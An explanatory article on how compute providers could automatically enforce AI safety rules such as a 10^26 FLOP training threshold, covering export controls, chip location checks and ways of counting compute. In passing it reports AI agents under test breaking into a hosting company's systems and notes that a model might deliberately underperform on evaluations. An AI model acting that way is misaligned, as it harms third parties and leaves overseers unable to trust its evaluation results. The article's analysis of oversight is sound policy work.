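# Automated enforcement of AI safety rules by compute providers: what it would take and where it could fail

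## What does it mean for a compute provider to enforce a safety rule?

Automated enforcement by compute providers is a proposed way to make AI developers follow safety rules. The largest AI systems run on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a fairly small number of companies operate. Under the proposal, these companies would check whether a computing job complies with an agreed rule, and would refuse, slow or stop it if it does not. Software or the chips themselves would do this, without an official ordering it in each case. Providers already cut off customers for fraud and abuse, but as of late 2026 no law appears to require any of them to stop a training run because it is unsafe.

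### Chips, training runs and thresholds

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, is the standard reference point in much of the literature. Operators mount accelerators in servers, often eight to a server, connect the servers into clusters with fast networks, and house the clusters in data centres that supply power and cooling. A compute provider is any organisation that operates accelerators at scale, for customers or for itself. The term covers both Amazon's cloud business, which rents chips out, and Meta, which mostly uses its own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses this broad definition so that a company cannot escape a rule by calling its usage internal.

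A workload is a computing task that runs on hardware. In training, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In inference, the finished model produces outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Training a leading model occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months, while running one copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips.

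A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a multiplication or addition. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP, and readers often confuse the two because their abbreviations are so similar. A common estimate of the total is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a training run, uses this estimate and counts only the parameters active for a given token. By this method, a model with one trillion active parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

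A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting above 10^26 until it was revoked in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to regulate compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Large-scale compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a site of that size needs permits and a grid connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.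 Finally, few firms supply it. In the early 2020s, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. That concentration can erode, and Ansari warns that the period in which it makes chip-level controls practicable is narrowing.

These are all properties of the hardware, but a safety rule concerns what the hardware is doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that most data centres also host work unrelated to AI. The argument for enlisting providers starts from the fact that the company operating the machines can see much more of what they are doing.

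### Four roles, and how enforcement differs from reporting

Heim and colleagues describe four roles a compute provider could play. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft with locks, guards, access controls and network defences. As a record keeper, it retains information about who used how much hardware and when, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks claims, such as a customer's stated identity or a customer's claim that a workload is several small training runs rather than one large one. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off compute for a customer or workload that breaks the rules. Private firms in other industries have long played similar roles, and lawyers call them regulatory intermediaries. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding, and banks do much the same with customers and suspicious payments.

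Reporting to the government is separate from the four roles. Suppose a provider notices that a customer has begun a very large training run. If the provider has a duty to report, it sends a notice, and the run continues while an agency decides what to do. To intervene, the state still needs a legal power and someone willing to use it. If the provider instead has a duty to enforce, it takes away some or all of the compute itself, and the customer has to find someone with the power to undo that.

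Enforcement can be partial or total. A provider can withhold chips until the developer shows an approval, slow its access, reduce its share of the cluster, turn off one workload or close the account. Heim and colleagues compare the milder steps to a bank flagging a transaction for further review. They also insist on keeping verification and enforcement distinct. A provider might cut off a customer based on police intelligence that it never verified itself, or it might verify a violation that is then handled some other way, without a stoppage.

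### Where a block can sit

The bluntest way to enforce a rule is through the customer's account. The provider revokes access, and everything the customer was running stops, lawful or not. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. The provider needs to know little more than who the customer is, so this method suits rules about who may use compute. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* describes one such rule, which applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, not how they train their models.

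Large clusters also run scheduling software, which receives jobs, assigns accelerators to each and can pause or end them. This allows a narrower block, because the provider can refuse to give one job more than a set number of linked chips, or end that job without affecting the customer's others. Providers can apply a rule about how much compute a customer uses with only chip counts and hours. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing code or data. A rule about what a job contains requires more information. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not block a particular model specifically unless it looked at the customer's code or data, which providers' own terms largely rule out.

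Finally, the block can be built into the accelerator. The chip would check for an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, and would stop computing without one. This could bind the chip's owner without needing its cooperation each time. Account and scheduler blocks depend on the provider to apply them, so a company that trains its own models in its own data centres would have to cut itself off. A block in the chip is also the furthest from use. Ansari sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and places enforcement embedded in hardware among the least mature.

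Whether the provider is trying to stop a training run or a deployed model matters just as much. A training run at the frontier is one job on thousands of chips, usually in one place. Interrupting it directly harms only the developer, who can normally resume from a saved copy of the parameters. A deployed model may exist in many copies across several providers, and other people's services may depend on it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, notes that identity checks for training concern large, identifiable customers with long jobs, while those for inference concern a great many small requests, many of them generated by programs. Checking each request also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking each training run does not. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90% of AI workloads.

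Compute providers have good reason to focus enforcement on training, even though a model in training has not yet hurt anyone and most product regulation waits for the product. Sastry and colleagues accept that deployment needs rules of its own but think them inadequate for the most severe risks. A thief can copy a finished model and run it on modest hardware out of sight, and a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Providers have to stop a training run only once per attempt, but once the model exists they have to block it everywhere a copy turns up. This argument holds only if a run's size is some indication of its danger.

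### A rule at 10^26 FLOP

A hypothetical rule might bar any training run above 10^26 FLOP that lacks an approved safety assessment. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar form of enforcement, in which providers withhold compute for runs above a threshold until the developer proves that it has taken the required regulatory steps.

How big is such a run? Nvidia's stated peak for the H100, in the number format common in training, is 989 trillion operations per second. Real runs achieve less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second per H100 on clusters of 8,192 and 16,384 chips, or 38 to 43% of the peak. A round figure of 4 × 10^14 is therefore fair, and the rest is division:

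- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Each day of the run accounts for about 3.5% of the threshold. The servers alone would draw about 127 megawatts if we scale up the power figure from Sastry and colleagues.

The answer depends on how efficiently the run uses its chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second per chip on a cluster of 128 H100s. At that rate, the 100,000 chips would need only 21 days. Heim and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly twice as many chip-days as in the calculation above. Newer hardware shortens the run less than its specifications suggest. The B300 chips in *Beam Model Technical Report* have a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, but the developer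 got 18 to 21% of that in pretraining. That is 400 to 470 trillion, hardly more than an H100 achieved in training Llama 3. At 40%, 100,000 B300s would finish the run in 13 days. A provider that knows only the chip type and the hours used can therefore estimate a run's compute to within a factor of about two, which is enough to rule out nearly all customers but too imprecise for a run close to the threshold.

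Enforcing the rule takes five steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Write the rule. Somebody has to define what counts as one training run, which operations to include, and whose approval of a safety assessment is valid.
2. Observe. The provider gathers evidence of what the accelerators are doing, from reservations and billing records to power draw and network traffic.
3. Decide. Software compares the estimate with 10^26 and looks for a valid approval.
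4. Block. The account system, the scheduler or the chip withholds the computing.
5. Review. Someone hears the customer's objection, and lifts the block or confirms it.

The timing of enforcement matters more than the list suggests. A provider that only counts operations and acts when the total reaches 10^26 will act on day 29, when the developer already has a saved model trained with almost exactly the maximum permitted compute. To stop a much larger run before it gets that far, the provider has to decide near the start, using a forecast based on what the customer has reserved or declared.

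### What "automated" adds

Two recent American proposals follow the more familiar order, in which the government decides and the company then acts. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a serious incident had occurred, and the company would then carry out the order without giving the government direct access to its servers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that under a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension, at the request of the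 Commerce Department.

Under both bills, a person examines the case before the computing stops, whereas an automated block takes effect before any official or court has looked at it.

Speed is a weaker argument for automated enforcement of training runs than of a deployed system that has begun to spread through networks like a computer worm, one of the cases in which Heim and colleagues would have providers step in. Twenty-nine days is long enough for an official to read a file, and perhaps for a judge to hold a hearing. For training, the better argument is that the run can't proceed if nobody acts. Where the law works by orders, the run continues until an agency notices it and intervenes, so a slow or understaffed agency means no safeguard. Under the automated rule, the run waits until the developer produces an approval, so a slow agency delays the developer instead. The developer also bears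 the system's mistakes, because a wrong decision at this scale idles 2.4 million chip-hours a day until somebody completes the review, which would be the first time anyone had heard the developer's side.

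## What are providers and chipmakers already required to do?

The hypothetical rule takes its threshold of 10^26 FLOP from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order required developers to notify the government of training runs above that size, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers also had to share their safety test results and explain how they protected the model from theft. Anyone who held a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that their resellers abroad checked customers' identities.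 Commerce proposed such rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

All of these were duties to report, and none required anyone to stop a run. US law now requires more of compute providers than the order did, and sometimes requires them to turn customers away, but the new duties concern which companies use American chips and where those chips are.

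### How renting escaped the export controls

The United States bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that rented chips in a country such as Malaysia and used them over the internet. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it appeared not to, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

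BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Under a narrower rule from January 2026, some chips can be sold to China only if the company receiving them screens its users and keeps prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

### The remote-access rule

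BIS addressed rented chips in third countries with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule is binding while the agency collects comments on it. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports or transfers covered chips or servers needs a BIS licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from a restricted country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and 24 states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from one of them if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through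 a subsidiary elsewhere. The licence is a government permission on file that the chips do not check, so they would run without it.

The rule applies to transfers of hardware, and BIS defines a transfer broadly. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and has rented them to local firms since. In 2027 it agrees to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company based in Shanghai. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence before the new customer logs in. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that this applies to whoever possesses the equipment, even an operator that had no part in the original export. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given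 BIS the authority for all of this, but the rule is binding in the meantime.

Why 800 H100s are too many takes two lines of arithmetic. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The multiplication puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With Nvidia's stated peak for the H100 at 16 bits:

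- 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that about 750 H100 or H200 chips reach the limit, which amounts to rounding each chip up to 16,000 TPP. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. The B300 has at least 36,000 TPP by the same calculation, so 334 of them are enough.

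This is a small amount of hardware compared with the training runs that worry safety researchers. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that under the AI Diffusion Rule, a low-volume order could be more than twice as large and still not need an export licence. TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how much hardware a customer can use at once but not how long they can keep it. A company could rent 700 H100s for three years and stay below the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

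### What a supplier has to know

The rule makes it risky for a chip supplier not to ask who will use its products. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, and suppliers now have to find out how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns or controls them. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of those checks, according to The National Law Review (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. A data centre that cannot show who its customers are therefore risks losing its supply of chips.

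The checks also extend to customers' customers. In the preamble to the rule, BIS extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in that training or provides the company with models. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout.) Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts that this will require more due diligence from suppliers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks operators may have to amend their contracts to learn who their customers' customers are.

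An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that share resources and workloads over a network. It is less clear whether compute rented to different customers should also be added up. If the Malaysian operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has about 6.3 million TPP and the two together have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly resolve this case. Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group, which would leave both companies below the limit, while WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that all restricted companies receive. Anyone programming a scheduler to apply the limit has to choose one of these readings.

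The customer's use of the compute matters in only one case. An operator needs no licence if the compute is used only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier has to identify the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it performed. The exception depends on these statements being true, because counting the chips would not reveal whether the customer had begun training a language model on them.

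### What happens to existing customers

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application on that date is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to expect anything above 12 million TPP to count. BIS will decide applications case by case. An operator that continues without a licence faces future export restrictions, so BIS's leverage comes from its control over new chip shipments, not over chips already running.

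Operators will have to do much of the enforcing themselves. Katten advises them to forbid restricted companies from using or reselling their capacity, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Heim and colleagues would call such an operator a verifier when it checks ownership and an enforcer when it suspends the account. It could automate enforcement fairly easily, with a scheduler that refuses to give a Chinese customer more than 758 H100s. Verifying ownership is harder, because companies change hands and resellers may not disclose whom they serve, and the scheduler can be only as accurate as the customer records it relies on.

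The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers chips sent there too likely to end up with prohibited users. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports every month what it shipped, how much and to whom.

### Checking where a chip is

Customer checks are of little use if the chips are no longer in the data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and the US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The remote-access rule addresses the renting, but detecting smuggling requires knowing where the chips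 are.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. An answer from the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 by radio link, where signals travel about 50% faster.

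Congestion and detours on the network can only add delay, so a chip may look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A quick answer therefore shows that the chip is close to an approved site, while a slow one is inconclusive. The test locates the key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who managed to extract the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, it can't answer, and someone has to go and look for it.

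Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae, drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the options in the bill: site inspections, sworn statements by the companies, or a signal from the chip giving its location when it connects. The magazine considers the signal the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that it was also the cheapest. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

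The industry has disputed that this is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for this account, though Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable.

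The Act is close to becoming law. By November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it into the bill's final text, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that either tracks the location of exported chips or monitors the inventory, so it would not necessarily lead to delay-based checks.

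On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A year earlier, it had presented the software as a way for customers to monitor the performance of their chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and that Nvidia now says it is meant to help combat smuggling. The software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and Commerce Department auditors can use it to verify which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

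Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many GPUs as in the single cluster from the example of a 10^26 FLOP run. The requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, and no law mandates it yet. Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for providers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

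If the Chip Security Act passes, the government will only learn where a diverted chip has gone. Infobae points out that the Act would not allow anyone to disable the chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects. The chip, rather than the provider, would then block unlicensed use. Foster has presented the licence as a response to smuggling, but a government with this mechanism could later make licences depend on a safety assessment or any other condition.

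### Duties about how safely a model is built

The EU's AI Act regulates how safely companies build models. It calls these companies "providers", meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, not the company that runs the chips. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers can know before training ends that they will reach the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. A compute provider would also need this kind of forecast.

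Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A withdrawal takes a finished model off the European market but leaves the developer free to train the next one. None of these powers lets the Commission order a data-centre operator to cut off the developer's access to compute.

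Congress is considering a comparable proposal, the draft FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lawmakers are pursuing it separately from the chip measures in the defence bill.

Some leading developers chose to halt training on safety grounds in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, describes a pause of several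 weeks in its riskier training environments. OpenAI stopped more training in September and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. In each case, the company that wanted to train also decided when it was safe to resume.

Compute providers can also make such decisions under their own terms of service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft relied on its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. That ban covers what customers do with the technology, so it would not apply to a developer that had trained a dangerous model but had not yet harmed anyone. The law leaves a similar gap. The Malaysian operator may not give the Shanghai company its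 759th H100 without a licence, but neither the export rules nor the AI Act requires the operator to ask any customer whether the model in training has passed a safety test.

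## Can a safety rule be written so that a machine can apply it?

Suppose a law required compute providers to refuse any training run that could produce a dangerous model. A provider's scheduling software could not apply that rule, because nothing in a billing record or a power reading corresponds to "dangerous". Whoever writes the rule has to replace that word with something software can check, such as the number of operations in a run or a signature on a file. The replacement will not match exactly, so some dangerous models will fall outside the rule and some harmless ones inside it.

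Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators do most of that work before anyone acts if they write a rule, but leave it to a judge afterwards if they write a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that come up thousands of times. Frontier training runs are few and vary widely, so Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour a standard for them. But an automated block needs a rule, because no judge is present when the scheduler acts.

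In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a further difficulty, which he called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car. Hart thought that every general rule runs into such cases, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that officials have to settle them as they arise. A program will produce an answer for the toy car, but that answer may depend on wording its programmers chose without considering such a case.

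### Which rules software can decide

The kinds of rule below run roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Rule | What software can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed approval exists | The signature and the expiry date | Whether the approver was right |
| Only approved models may run | Whether a file is an exact copy | Whether an altered copy is still the same model |
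| Only permitted customers | Names and owners against a list | Whether the records are true |
| No more than a set amount of compute | Chip-hours multiplied by speed | Which jobs to add together |
| No training on certain data | The customer's own description | What the data contains |
| The model has passed an evaluation | A score against a pass mark | Whether the score reflects the danger |
| Safeguards are "adequate" | Nothing directly | The entire question |

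A machine can easily check an approval because the check takes only arithmetic. The approver signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Software with access to a model's file can recognise an approved model almost as reliably by computing the file's hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. But if a customer rounds the parameters to save memory, the hash no longer matches, even though the model behaves much as before. Hashes are also little help during training, which changes the parameters at every step.

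Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot check what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without access to code and data. They hope that confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a customer's data hidden from the provider, will eventually let customers prove such facts without disclosing anything else. Even if a provider had full access, a rule's wording could let developers avoid it. The 2023 executive order set its lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. The computer scientist Sara Hooker points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping such data below half of the total.

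Evaluations produce scores, which are easy to compare with a pass mark but hard to trust. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain that small changes to a question can change the result considerably, and that it is very hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Developers can pick favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. An evaluation also needs a model to test, and none exists before a training run starts. The "approved safety assessment" in the 10^26 rule therefore has to be largely a judgement about what the developer intends to build, how its earlier models behaved, and what it will do if tests during training go badly.

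### The 10^26 rule, line by line

A scheduler that applied the rule would go through these steps for each new job:

1. Is the job training? If not, allow it.
2. Find every earlier job that belongs to the same run.
3. Add up the operations those jobs have performed (D, for done).
4. Add up the operations that the customer has reserved or declared for the rest of the run, including this job (P, for planned).
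5. If D + P is 10^26 or less, allow the job.
6. Otherwise, look for an approval that names this run, covers at least D + P operations, has not expired and carries a recognised approver's signature.
7. If there is one, allow the job. If not, refuse it and tell the customer why.

Line 1 requires measurements that distinguish training from other work. The other lines involve choices that the rule's ordinary wording left open.

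Line 4 has to express a developer's plan as a number. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A court can infer intention from emails and budgets, but a scheduler has only reservations and declarations. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* recounts that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check the identity of customers using enough compute to train a covered model. Without a time limit, almost any cluster provides enough compute, since even a small one would eventually reach that total. A customer who books 100,000 H100s for 60 days could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations but might use all of them for inference.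 The scheduler can either stop that customer or accept a declaration that no training is planned, which a dishonest developer could also sign.

Line 5 treats an estimate as exact. The European Commission (2025) advises developers on two ways of estimating training compute, from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture, and accepts a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that sees only chip types and hours may be wrong by a factor of two. If it blocks only when it is sure of a violation, it has to wait until its estimate reaches 2 × 10^26. To catch every violation, it has to block at an estimate of 5 × 10^25, which will stop some developers who are at half the limit.

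### What counts towards the total

The hardest question, in line 2, is what counts as one run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, saves the parameters, closes the job and opens a new one that continues from there for another 6 × 10^25. If every job is a separate run, the scheduler allows both, and the developer ends up with a model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a run is everything a customer trains in a year, the scheduler stops this developer, but it also stops a company that trains five unrelated models at 3 × 10^25 each.

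A better definition treats two jobs as part of the same run if the later one starts from the parameters the earlier one produced. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat a model as the same one from the start of its large pre-training run (the main phase of training, on a broad mass of data) through all later development, unless another company modifies it significantly, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The parameter-based definition also covers what *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again and saves 20 to 76% of the compute. But to apply this definition, the provider has to know where a customer's starting parameters came from, which may be another company's data centre.

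**Fine-tuning** is further training, usually much shorter, on selected data. If a hospital adapts a freely available model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the adapted model's total includes that compute, and the scheduler would require approval for a job that takes an afternoon. To avoid this, SB 1047 would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at 14.4%. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, 15% is 1.5 × 10^25, half of SB 1047's figure.

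Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They reason that later stages of training usually take about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. They also note that many companies repeat these stages many times for the same model. This reasoning was sound in 2024 but is much weaker now, because in July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. If a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP on each stage, a scheduler that applies a limit of 10^26 FLOP to pre-training alone will allow a project that uses 1.9 × 10^26. California's law counts the original run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

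Developers increasingly train on text that another model has written. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion active parameters uses 10^25 FLOP to write five trillion tokens. The Commission counts this compute toward the training total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. To a provider, however, the job that writes the text is inference, which line 1 allows without adding it to any total. If three models later train on the same text, someone also has to decide whether to count the full amount toward each model or a third.

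In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using around 10^25. When the Commission decides whether a distilled model falls under its rules for general-purpose AI, it also counts the original model's compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Counting this way would be severe in an automatic block, because a small model made to run on a phone would need approval based on the original's compute, even though it may have only a fraction of the original's ability.

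**Failed attempts.** Suppose a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^25 FLOP because of a software fault, then plans to start again from scratch using 7 × 10^25. If the failed run's compute counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the scheduler refuses the second attempt, even though the finished model would be well under the limit. If it doesn't count, a developer can call a run a failure and secretly continue from its saved parameters. A definition that counts only the compute that went into the final model's parameters handles both cases correctly, provided the developer is honest about where the second attempt starts.

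The most workable version of the rule would therefore track a model's parameters, counting all the compute the original developer uses to change them and counting other companies' changes only above 15%. It would include the compute used for synthetic data that the developer generated for the run, and exclude attempts whose parameters nobody used again. It would count a teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total only if the student is itself large, which means choosing another threshold. The rule would fit on a page, but a scheduler could apply it only by relying on the developer's account of what each job is for. Ansari observes that the EU and US thresholds have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

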